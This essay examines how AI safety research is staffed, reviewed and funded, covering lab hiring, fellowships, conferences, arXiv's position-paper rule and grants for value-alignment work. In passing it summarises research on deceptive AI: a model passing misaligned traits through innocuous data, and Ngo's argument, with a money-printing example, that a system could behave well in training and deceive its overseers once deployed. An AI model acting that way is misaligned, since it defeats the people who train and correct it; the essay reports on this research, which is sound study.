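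MATS found that CodeSignal scores had almost no relation to how mentors later rated its researchers. Anthropic may use harder or more relevant tasks, and a company with a very large codebase has more reason than a training programme to test programming. But nobody outside the company can check whether its tests predict good alignment research.

Anthropic also questions candidates about ethics. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, applicants go through up to five rounds, including a "culture interview" about their values and ethical dilemmas. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Candidates also describe a moral dilemma they have faced. These questions seem designed to test character and commitment. A candidate could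 answer them well without knowing how an AI system should choose between two moral theories.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

The Anthropic Fellows Program lets the company watch outsiders do research before it decides whether to hire them. Fellows spend four months on an empirical question and aim to finish with a paper or other public product. Mentors from Anthropic pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and develop it with them. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic paid fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over four months. The programme also provides about $15,000 a month for computing.

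Applicants don't need a doctorate, papers or experience in machine learning. Anthropic says it cares much more about their ability to carry out research, and that successful fellows have come from fields including physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. cleverhack quotes an estimate that about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications were accepted.

One project shows what fellows can finish in four months. They studied "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They had a "teacher" model that loved owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even after the researchers had carefully filtered the data. This happened only when the two models shared a base model. The result was surprising, and it was relevant to safety because misaligned behaviour spread in the same way. It was also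 easy to judge, since anyone could compare the student's preferences before and after training.

Mentors now cover scalable oversight, AI control, interpretability, security and model welfare, among other subjects. Model welfare, which includes the moral status of AI systems, is the closest of these to moral philosophy, but fellows still work on empirical questions. The programme has separate tracks for security, reinforcement learning, the performance of machine-learning systems, and economics and policy, but none for research on what AI should value.

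| Outcome | First cohort | All fellows since early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a paper or published their work | Over 80% | Over 65% |
| Joined Anthropic full-time | Over 40% | Over 35% of past cohorts |

The figures for the first cohort come from an earlier advertisement by Anthropic, and the later figures cover more than 200 people. The apparent fall in publications may mean little, because the first figure counts papers produced and the second counts work published, and recent fellows may still be writing. If all 200 had finished, more than 70 would have joined the company. That is a high rate for a four-month placement, but only one in sixty applicants was accepted, and those people might have found similar jobs without it. Anthropic doesn't publish what fellows work on afterwards, so the figures can't show whether a measurable first project led anyone to work on a harder question.

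There is less documentation on other laboratory programmes. Anthropic recently added a residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. OpenAI has advertised for an alignment programme manager whose duties may include running fellowships. Google DeepMind encourages interested staff to advise outside researchers, often on projects that don't require access to a laboratory. Many former members of its team now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI.

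### What employers told MATS in 2024

In early 2024, MATS asked employers what kinds of researcher they needed. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by Ryan Kidd and three colleagues, draws on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. It sorts people into three types:

- **Connectors** develop new research directions by linking theory with experiments.
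- **Iterators** run many experiments and learn quickly from the results.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but are most useful as managers or communicators.

Laboratories most wanted experienced iterators, because they had a large backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators. Most of these organisations existed to pursue their founder's idea, so they had little use for another connector. Groups of 10 to 30 people most wanted amplifiers. Many interviewees said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors", which would make connectors at most about 3% of new staff.

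Even the connectors in the study were seldom pure theorists, since most could design and run experiments. The study is good evidence that employers preferred experimenters to other technical researchers. But Kidd and his colleagues excluded ethics from their definition of technical AI safety, so the study can't show how many employers would have hired someone to study values.

The preference for iterators may have been stronger because they are easier to select. The study suggests choosing between them by comparing the number of papers by two otherwise similar postdocs, or how quickly two candidates with the same CodeSignal score finished the test. Interviewees mostly recommended finding good connectors through conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. But the backlog was a separate reason to hire iterators, and would have remained even if connectors had been easy to recognise.

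MATS decided to favour iterators in admissions, partly because it thought that with enough experience they would often do well in connectors' roles. However, interviewees repeatedly said that study and experiments alone don't fully develop conceptual skill, which also takes regular argument with people who know the field. The report therefore recommended treating the programme as a residency for connectors, and warned that judging them by short-term results would harm their development.

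Commenters questioned whether employers' wishes were the right guide. One said that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A founder with a new idea may be very valuable to the field without filling any vacancy. Someone familiar with hiring at Anthropic's interpretability team also objected to the ranking, saying that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager.

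### Employers' expectations since then

MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers still preferred iterators for technical research, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI did more of the routine experimental work. In a later comment, Teichman wrote that laboratories admitted automation would largely replace iterators' skills within a few years, and that they were already looking for people with some of a connector's skills, or at least extremely good research taste.

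Employers trusted the judgement of people who had worked with a candidate more than they trusted interviews, credentials or papers. Some said that three-month fellowships were often too short to show who could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. A trial that short could reveal whether someone can pick a good next experiment, but much less about a person whose best idea needs a year of work.

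Seniority has also become more important. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the evidence, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships that year, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The field has too few experienced researchers to supervise everyone who finishes. Employers who can't spare a supervisor want people who need little help, so a promising beginner with an unusual question is at a disadvantage because of both their inexperience and their choice of question.

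### What students are told to learn

Career advice mostly points students towards programming and experiments. The careers office at USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, tells them strong Python is the main technical requirement for the Anthropic Fellows Program. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* (gw, 2024) answers the questions junior people most often ask at conferences, but only for those seeking jobs in empirically leaning research. Students can prepare for such jobs at the ARENA bootcamp, which cleverhack calls the "skills on-ramp" to the research programmes. It is free but requires Python and some university mathematics.

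This is sound advice for anyone who wants a laboratory job. A student with six months can finish a bootcamp and a small experiment, and both will help in several applications. A student who spent those months on whose values an AI should follow might write an essay that would interest Anthropic's recruiters, but the work wouldn't prepare them for the coding interview. These guides are evidence of what students are told, but not of how many would have chosen questions about values if the advice had been different.

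Some of the advice is also becoming outdated. 80,000 Hours still reports Google DeepMind's rough test of whether an engineer could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. With a coding agent, the same person might now need far less time, and success would be weaker evidence of their programming skill.

### When models write the code

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

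Automation can change which human skill is scarce. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and coding agents make the technical work ten times faster:

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | 70 hours | 7 hours |
| Choosing the question and interpreting results | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Saved by someone twice as fast at the technical work | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
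| Saved by someone twice as fast at the rest | 15 hours | 15 hours |

Without agents, the better programmer saves more than twice as much time as the better judge of problems, but with agents, the better judge saves over four times as much as the better programmer. Good judgement is probably worth more than the time it saves, because it also prevents people from finishing projects that never mattered.

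But a laboratory could understand this and still select people with technical tests, because it can mark a coding test in an hour and two assessors will usually agree on the result. Finding out whether a candidate chooses good problems may take months. Automation would then make judgement more valuable without making it easier to recognise in candidates.

Hiring in 2026 gives some support to each possibility. Google DeepMind has changed its tests the most. Its AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, now allows coding agents in every engineering interview and expects most candidates who refuse them to fail. It has dropped the short programming puzzles common in the industry and designed its first interview so that long practice helps little. The team says it mostly cares how productive people will be with strong agents. It also says that conceptual arguments about future systems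 guide its work more than they guide other laboratories' safety teams, and admits that this has made it late to some useful work on current models. Even so, its researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers, and it expects to put more of its effort into implementing safety measures.

Anthropic's published hiring material has changed less. Under its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), candidates may not use AI in live interviews or take-home tests unless the company says otherwise, because it wants to see how they think. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), an advertisement posted on 30 June, repeats word for word the main requirements of its *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* from spring 2024. The company automated most of its coding in the two years between them. Recruiters often reuse old text, so interviewers may have changed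 what they look for even though the advertised requirements stayed the same.

The wording of OpenAI's job advertisements now emphasises judgement somewhat more. In late 2024, OpenAI listed writing fast, clean code first among the duties of an alignment researcher. For its Alignment team, it now seeks someone who can form a hypothesis, test it and decide what the evidence supports. Yet the Alignment Science team still gives competitive programming and mathematics contests as examples of a strong record in solving technical problems. Contest results are among the easiest achievements to compare, and AI systems now match or beat the best human contestants in both kinds of contest.

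Laboratories may also have a good reason to keep testing applicants' engineering skills. Teichman's interviewees found that senior engineers used AI tools much more effectively than juniors because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted it and had to rewrite it later. If checking a model's work requires the skills once needed to do it, technical tests could remain useful even when people write almost no code.

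This makes the skill-building claim less certain. Agents let a beginner try more ideas in a year, so they should get more practice choosing questions and interpreting results. But a beginner who never debugs an experiment may not learn to recognise a bad one. Employers also expect to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, so there may be fewer jobs to learn in. MATS now offers a partial alternative, a salaried residency of 6 to 24 months for people with long research agendas of their own, but it takes at most 30 people a year.

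Giving more weight to judgement in hiring would not necessarily help someone who studies what AI should value. The judgement that laboratories describe is mostly about which experiment to run next and what its result means. A researcher can become very good at both without having to decide whose interests an AI system should serve.

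## Where conceptual alignment work can be published and reviewed

A laboratory can get to know a fellow by working with them for four months, but most funders and employers have to rely on what an applicant has already published. If a journal or conference has accepted a paper, funders and employers know that people outside the project have read it and judged it sound. This matters most when they can't evaluate the subject themselves, which is common with conceptual research. Review can also improve the work if the reviewers understand the question.

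### Who reviews, and what they want

ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27% of the submissions and 39% of those that reached a final decision.

Conferences find many of their reviewers among the authors who submit papers that year. This makes reviewers easier to find, but a philosophical argument may go to someone who has read none of the work it answers. The Alignment Journal's *An Alignment Journal*, a plan for a new academic journal, describes conference reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (Zou and Thakkar, 2025) reports that authors at AI conferences increasingly complain of poor reviews. ICLR responded in 2025 with an AI agent that suggested how reviewers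 could make their comments clearer and more useful.

At a philosophy journal, an editor usually asks a few specialists to review a paper. They want an original argument and don't expect an experiment. The plan for the new journal describes traditional journals as slow, conservative and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature or the problems behind it. Some still publish work on the subject. Philosophical Studies has published a special issue on AI safety, which includes a paper by Elliott Thornley on the shutdown problem. His work on that problem also won a contest prize in 2023.

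On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, members can post without waiting for a reviewer, and whoever is interested replies.

| | Machine-learning conference | Philosophy journal | Alignment Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Anonymous researchers, many of them authors of other submissions | Specialists whom an editor invites | Any interested member |
| Time to a response | About three months | Often many months | Hours or days |
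| What counts | A new method or analysis, usually with a test of it | An original argument that answers earlier work | No fixed standard |

The wait is a problem for anyone on a short grant. AAAI, another large AI conference, set a deadline of 1 August 2025 for full papers and announced final decisions 14 weeks later, on 8 November. If every attempt takes that long and has a 27% chance of success, an author who submits up to twice has a 47% chance (1 − 0.73²) of being accepted within 28 weeks, which is longer than a six-month grant.

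### From a forum post to ICLR

Richard Ngo posted *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on 11 August 2022, as an introduction for people who already knew machine learning. ICLR later accepted a heavily revised version by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024).

Both versions argue that ordinary training could produce an AI system that only appears to be aligned. One of Ngo's readers gave the example of a system trained to raise a country's GDP in current prices. The system works out that printing money would raise the figure fastest, but that its developers would correct it if they saw it do so. It therefore behaves well throughout training, which rewards the good behaviour without changing the system's goal, and starts printing money once deployed.

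| | Forum report, 2022 | ICLR paper, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as | A first-person introduction | A position paper |
| Structure | Three phases of training | Three dangerous properties that training could produce |
| A system's goals | Outcomes it robustly represents as having high value | Outcomes it consistently plans towards, using its own predictions of what its actions will cause |
| New experiments | None | Two tests of GPT-4 |
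| Ideas for further research | In the report | In an appendix |

In the paper, Ngo and colleagues don't attribute particular changes to reviewers, but they evidently wrote one passage with reviewers in mind. In a "note for this reviewed manuscript", they say their main contribution is conceptual analysis, which they call typical of ICLR position papers, and that they used long endnotes to make their reasoning about future systems less vague. They had settled the main argument earlier, since Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's preprint of 1 September 2023 already sets out the same three properties.

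The tests concern "situational awareness", a system's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. In the first, GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. In the second, it judged whether news articles could have been part of its initial training data, and it was right every time. It used what it knew about when that data ended, and could use other clues in the text even without explicit dates.

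These results strengthen one step of the argument, because in 2022 Ngo could only predict that future systems would have this kind of knowledge. But answering questions about itself when asked is still far from a system using the answers, unprompted, to mislead its supervisors. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they didn't test whether GPT-4 could tell training from deployment. The most disputed step is the one from a system that could deceive people to a system with a goal that gives it a reason to. That step still depends on argument and on other researchers' evidence about simpler systems.

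The new definition of a goal is probably a bigger improvement than the tests. A researcher using it would look inside a system for representations of outcomes, predictions about which actions lead to them, and signs that the system uses both to choose what to do. A researcher who found only the first two could conclude that the system has no goals in this sense.

The paper also became narrower. In 2022, Ngo distinguished constraints, such as honesty, from positive goals, such as human wellbeing, and observed that people disagree greatly about which positive goals to aim for. The main text of the conference version drops this discussion. It calls a goal aligned if it matches widespread human preferences about how AI should behave, with honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness as examples, and leaves the philosophical definition of alignment out of scope. This is sensible in a nine-page paper,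 but it removes the part closest to the question of what an AI system should value.

Ngo's report *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* received some useful criticism on LessWrong long before the paper reached ICLR. The report said that advanced AI will process signals "orders of magnitude faster" than brains. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, titled *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, pointed out that larger models usually run more slowly and that the language models of the time produced text at about the speed of human thought. Ngo agreed that his wording was probably misleading and rewrote it there to stress improvements in algorithms, but the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum still has the original wording.

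Another commenter, who tried to read the report as a sceptical machine-learning researcher would, complained that the whole argument that AI systems would collude to deceive their supervisors was in a single footnote. That argument is no longer in the main text of the ICLR paper, though it may have been cut for other reasons.

A later forum reviewer thought the paper was worse than an earlier series by Ngo but still among the best introductions to the subject. Ngo preferred the paper because it came closer to concepts researchers might study directly. Another commenter believed that no major machine-learning conference had previously accepted a general argument that misaligned AI threatens human survival.

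ICLR's decision shows that a conference can accept a mainly conceptual paper. The two tests needed little more than access to GPT-4 and suitable questions and articles, so a newcomer could add similar tests to their own argument. This gives conceptual researchers a practical reason to learn some experimental methods, whether or not experiments make them better at philosophy.

### arXiv's rule on position papers

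Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a preprint server, before peer review. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section will now consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reports that authors must supply proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. Previously, moderators accepted review articles and position papers at their own discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*.

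arXiv made the rule because it was receiving too many papers that people could produce quickly with language models. According to 404 Media, arXiv described many of them as "little more than annotated bibliographies". Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, said in a post quoted by MEXC that the decision was driven by a big increase in AI-assisted surveys, and that moderators didn't have the resources to tell good surveys from bad ones. The rule also covers position papers, although his explanation was about surveys. arXiv may extend it to other subjects if they have the same problem.

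Funders that set a high bar for conceptual proposals explained that their staff might not recognise the good ones. arXiv has in effect left similar judgements about papers to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are already overloaded.

The rule reverses the usual order by requiring position papers to be accepted for publication before they appear on arXiv. Ngo and colleagues posted a preprint there well before ICLR accepted their paper. Under the present rule, if moderators had classed it as a position paper, Ngo and colleagues would have had to wait for the acceptance, and readers might have found the paper much later. A paper with a theorem or an experiment can still go up immediately. Szabo and Modgil's paper on weighing ethical theories contains a formal result, so it could probably count as ordinary research, but an essay that only argued for one way of setting the weights might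 not.

Nobody seems to have counted how many conceptual papers the rule has kept off arXiv. Authors can still post on a philosophy archive such as PhilPapers or on a forum, but they will reach fewer machine-learning researchers. The rule hurts newcomers most, because readers are more likely to look for a well-known researcher's essay wherever it appears.

### Openings at conferences

Since arXiv's rule requires acceptance first, conferences that invite position papers have become more important. Two of the largest, ICML and NeurIPS, have run separate tracks for them. Conference workshops are quicker and accept less finished work. Re-Align, a workshop at ICLR 2026, invited position papers of up to five pages by 5 February and promised decisions by 1 March. But workshop papers usually don't count as formal publications, and workshop acceptance doesn't satisfy arXiv's rule because arXiv says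 that workshop review generally falls short of traditional peer review.

AAAI created a special track on alignment for its January 2026 conference in Singapore. The call for papers (AAAI, 2025) includes two topics close to value-specification research: how to model a diverse set of human preferences accurately, and how to involve affected communities in shaping the values that AI systems follow. Open Philanthropy had nothing comparable among its 21 research areas in 2025.

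Reviewers judged submissions by their relevance to alignment, engagement with earlier work, novelty and quality of evaluation. A new perspective or analysis could count as novel, even without a new method. The last criterion would be harder for Szabo and Modgil to meet, because reviewers judged whether authors had evaluated their approach well enough to "prove its utility". Their hospital example illustrates the framework, but it doesn't prove that a robot should use it. Authors had to choose between this track and the main conference in advance, since AAAI would not move papers between them.

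AAAI (2026) has published the track's papers. The first is about a technique for making language models more aware of risk, but one title is not enough to judge the whole volume, and the organisers do not appear to have reported how many of the accepted papers are mainly conceptual.

### Two views of the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum's founders thought a forum was more promising than a journal or conference because peer review would be faster and more comprehensive. The corrections to Ngo's report support this view. A forum also attracts people who care about a post, whereas an editor has to guess who might care. Authors can update their work on a forum at any time.

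But only a few posts get such attention. According to the plan for the Alignment Journal, all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has checked a post. Universities treat comments as informal, so experts get little credit for writing them, even if pointing out an error saves a post's author months of work.

The organisers of ILIAD, a series of alignment conferences with a mathematical focus, describe mutual hostility between academics and alignment researchers. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and reinvent existing ideas, while some alignment researchers find academics slow, too concerned with credentials and unwilling to confront hard problems. The organisers see substantial truth in many of these complaints.

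The site organises some reviews in which readers assess older posts, as they did with Ngo's. These reviews help people decide what is still worth reading, but they come too late to improve most work and don't give the author a formal publication.

### ILIAD's proceedings

ILIAD's organisers made a more formal attempt to review the kind of work that appears on the forum. About 120 people attended their first conference, in Berkeley in August and September 2024, and the listed speakers included John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant. The organisers scheduled the third for 3–7 August 2026 and planned for 150 to 200 people. Tickets are free and participants lead many of the sessions, so someone can present an unfinished idea without having written a paper.

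The first issue of the conference proceedings contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organisers randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Reviewers also struggled to apply a consistent standard. Even so, the organisers thought the quality was good overall and received enough submissions to continue.

For the second issue, in 2025, they aimed for a decision within two months and offered reviewers $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's contributions and weaknesses and who should read it. The total came to about $850 per paper.

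One example is a paper by Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, on whether an agent has reason to rewrite its own way of making decisions. He studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, which roughly means choosing the best policy in advance instead of deciding after each observation. He proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it trusts that it will follow its own advice and the decision problem is fair by his definition.

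The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions and that readers who want new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He thought the main contribution was a clearer idea of what makes a decision problem fair. If researchers could agree on a definition of fairness, they might be able to compare decision theories without assuming the answer.

An outsider can learn much more from Herrmann's summary than from knowing that a paper was accepted, because Herrmann explains both the purpose and the limits of the work. In 2016, MIRI's academic reviewers judged several papers as isolated technical results, and few people outside the institute could say what the papers were for. A funder still can't tell from Herrmann's summary whether decision theory will make AI any safer.

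### A journal for alignment

The same organisers have since helped to start a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal. It began in 2026 by inviting selected papers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It launched with eight senior editors, including Kosoy, and its donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its parent organisation is Principles of Intelligence, which also runs the PIBBSS fellowship.

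The plan for its review process keeps the reviewer abstract and raises the pay. One possible scheme starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for every week before a four-week deadline. Writing the reviewer abstract earns another $300. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and chosen for the abstract, would therefore pay:

2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500

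The organisers expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They admit that paying reviewers could weaken their other motives or tempt editors to favour friends. Reviewers know who the authors are but stay anonymous during the review. The editors normally publish the reviewers' names if they accept the paper, and the authors may publish the discussion if the editors reject it.

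The journal's standards are almost the opposite of a funder's preference for quick measurements. An article must advance a principled understanding of AI, and its main claim must remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong" qualifies. The editors also want negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain, so a researcher who gets stuck on a hard problem could still publish.

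The journal's editors will reject most benchmark papers without review, along with papers on training methods evaluated mainly by performance. Wang, Huang and colleagues' work on making models follow rulebooks would probably need a stronger theoretical point to be considered. Position essays also need a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The journal normally requires a preprint but makes an exception for types of paper that the relevant server does not accept, so arXiv's rule on position papers does not exclude them.

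It is less clear how well the journal will serve research on values. The editors welcome moral philosophy, including metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true), and social choice theory (the study of how to combine people's preferences). Szabo and Modgil's work is close to both. But the editors say they are currently unlikely to review papers on the ethics, governance and social effects of AI, and work on whose values should count could easily fall into that category.

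In the comments on *An Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel's first announcement of the journal, someone who was evidently Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked about very speculative philosophy. The reply was that a new technical journal takes a risk if it also publishes work in fields with less objective standards, because even "a slight perception of softness" could hurt it, and that the journal needs a good editor in a field before it can review papers there. But a journal that excluded the work that matters would be pointless, the reply continued, and a list of model papers would help make the case for philosophy. Benson-Tilsen suggested a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky on decision theory. He also linked to his own essays on what values are as examples of the kind of investigation he wanted the journal to allow, though he thought the essays themselves probably couldn't be published in a journal.

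## Who pays for and employs people to study what AI should value

Some people are paid to study whose values an AI system should follow, although this research has few natural places to publish. At least eight philosophers work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. So the strongest form of the structural-bias claim, that nobody researches value specification, is false. But most of those who pay for this work decide in advance which part of the question they want answered, and how soon.

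### Ten grants for a democratic process

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide which rules AI systems should follow, within the law (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Applicants could choose from a list of questions or write their own. One question was how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes. Another was which principles should guide an AI on subjects such as women's rights, where human rights and local customs may conflict, and whether its answers should depend on where the user lives.

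The winning teams had 14 weeks to build a prototype of a process through which members of the public could answer the second question, try it on at least 500 people, release their code and publish a report. The teams did not have to answer the question themselves, and OpenAI said that specific answers mattered less than advances in the process. It encouraged teams to measure things like participants' satisfaction and changes in polarisation. One of its criteria was "legibility", meaning how easily people could understand and trust the process.

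Suppose a team chose the question about women's rights. It could recruit 250 people in each of two countries, have them discuss some draft rules, and record their votes. If 80% supported a rule in one country and 40% in the other, the team would have a clear result to show, but somebody would still have to decide whether the AI should follow the same rule in both countries.

A good argument for OpenAI's approach is that if the public has a right to a say in these rules, even a well-argued answer from a philosopher can't replace a fair process. But the programme could only fund people who accepted that view or were willing to work within it. A researcher who thought majorities are often wrong about minorities' rights could propose safeguards for minorities, which OpenAI wanted, but not a two-year study of when a majority should be overruled.

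Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the ten grants. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), far more than ten teams were qualified. OpenAI staff and outside experts in democratic governance chose winners whose backgrounds included law, journalism, peace-building and machine learning. The teams presented their ideas at a "Demo Day" in September, about two months after learning they had won.

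One team produced guidelines on several subjects, including vaccine information, that each won over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. More polling can't settle whether an AI should follow people's current opinions or something more stable. OpenAI suggested that a good process would capture values that are harder to change and perhaps more fundamental. The teams had finished their reports by the time this conceptual problem emerged from their experiments.

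### The promised follow-up

In January 2024 OpenAI said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. The team would build a system for feeding public input into OpenAI's models and run pilots with the winners' prototypes. OpenAI advertised for research engineers to do this work. A VentureBeat article, *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*, was openly sceptical of the plan.

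OpenAI did form the team. By February 2025 it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). A larger result followed in August, 19 months after the promise. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers drafted changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

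The programme therefore had some effect on the rules, so it seems to have been more than publicity. But in 2023 OpenAI had defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides. In the 2025 survey, people judged answers separately, on prompts OpenAI had selected, and employees made the decisions. The researchers did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledged most of these limits and called the work an early experiment. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of authority.

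OpenAI's account of the survey lists four core contributors and doesn't describe any use of the ten teams' prototypes. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published anything on what happened to all ten teams after their grants ended.

### The Meaning Alignment Institute

One of the ten teams, Democratic Fine-Tuning, came from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a small non-profit led by Joe Edelman and colleagues. Its chatbot discussed difficult situations with people and wrote "value cards" describing what mattered to them in each case. After a trial with 500 Americans, the team combined the cards into a "moral graph" showing which values participants considered wiser than others. In March 2024 the institute released a paper, also funded by OpenAI, on how to turn such answers into a training target for language models.

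Edelman had done the slow conceptual work before any AI company paid for a prototype. He set out his theory of values in 2022, drawing on philosophers such as Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, and the grant later paid for a demonstration of it.

The next step was harder to fund. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord asked donors on Manifund to fund a four-to-six-month project to train an open model on this kind of data. The budget covered two full-time staff, a part-time engineer, computing and paid evaluators. The appeal raised $5,550, of which $5,000 came from Ryan Lowe, who was advising the project, and $500 from Ivan Vendrov, who had worked on the earlier project. Everyone else gave $50 in total. Other sources covered the rest of the budget, including a commitment of $25,000.

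Lowe's career is the clearest evidence for the skill-building claim, which predicts a move from measurable work to research on values. At OpenAI he worked on InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback. He then spent months looking for the best teams working on how to align AI with human values, and now helps lead the institute's research. But he was an established researcher who could choose his subject and help pay for his own research, which few graduates of a training programme could do.

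The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $149,000 for the institute in 2025, including $60,000 it had already awarded as an advance. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI share of that round at about $29 million, so the institute's share was roughly 0.5% of the AI funding. The institute also had support from ARIA, a British public funder, whose *Safeguarded AI* lists it among six teams working on how to connect the programme's mathematics with social values and institutions. The institute's project is to build a field around better formal models of society. ARIA set aside £3.4 million for the call, or about £570,000 per team if it divided the money equally. ARIA has since closed the call and now describes the programme's aim as using AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

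Figures for the institute's staff vary widely because they count different things. Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, from July 2025, describes a group of more than 30 researchers, and Edelman counts a network of over 50 across his research programmes. But most of these people have jobs elsewhere. An undated recruitment page, Meaning Alignment Institute's *Join as a Researcher*, says the institute has no paid research positions for now and coordinates people at other institutions. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context*, part of a survey of the alignment field, estimates that the wider line of research the institute belongs to has the equivalent of five full-time researchers, which is what 50 people would add up to if each gave it half a day a week.

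The Meaning Alignment Institute was still active in February 2026, when Klingefjord published a post about Anthropic's new constitution, but it does not seem to have published its 2026 budget. Its undated project list, *Research Applications*, marks one project as funded and has a separate section for projects still seeking money.

### Predicting moral judgements at Duke

OpenAI also gave researchers at Duke University $1 million over three years, the same amount it gave the ten democratic teams combined. It disclosed part of the award in a tax filing, according to SENSI's repost of a TechCrunch report, *OpenAI is funding research into ‘AI morality’*. The ethicist Walter Sinnott-Armstrong led the project with Jana Schaich Borg. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Duke University moral algorithms funded by OpenAI* describes the goal as developing algorithms that predict people's moral judgements in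 medicine, law and business when morally relevant considerations conflict.

Researchers can score a prediction by checking it against people's answers, but they can't score a moral argument that way. If 70 out of 100 people would give a scarce kidney to the younger of two patients, a program that always predicts "the younger" scores 70%, even if the other 30 people have better reasons.

For an earlier project, the Duke researchers received $205,147 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which is interested in large questions about human life. *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* proposed using algorithms to reduce errors in people's judgements caused by ignorance, confusion and partiality. An algorithm might notice, for example, that a tired doctor is departing from principles the doctor normally accepts. That would be useful, but it treats those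 principles as the standard, and someone else would have to examine whether they are right.

Three years suits slow research far better than 14 weeks, but OpenAI's grant ended in 2025 and little about the work it paid for is public. Sinnott-Armstrong told TechCrunch that he would "not be able to talk" about it. There seems to be no public record of a renewal.

### Philosophers on the payroll

The best-paid jobs are at AI labs. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, was the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the values it wants its model Claude to have. Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had worried Wei Dai, wrote parts of it. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) also lists Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales and Atoosa Kasirzadeh at Google DeepMind. The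 Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* adds Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind and mentions six-figure salaries.

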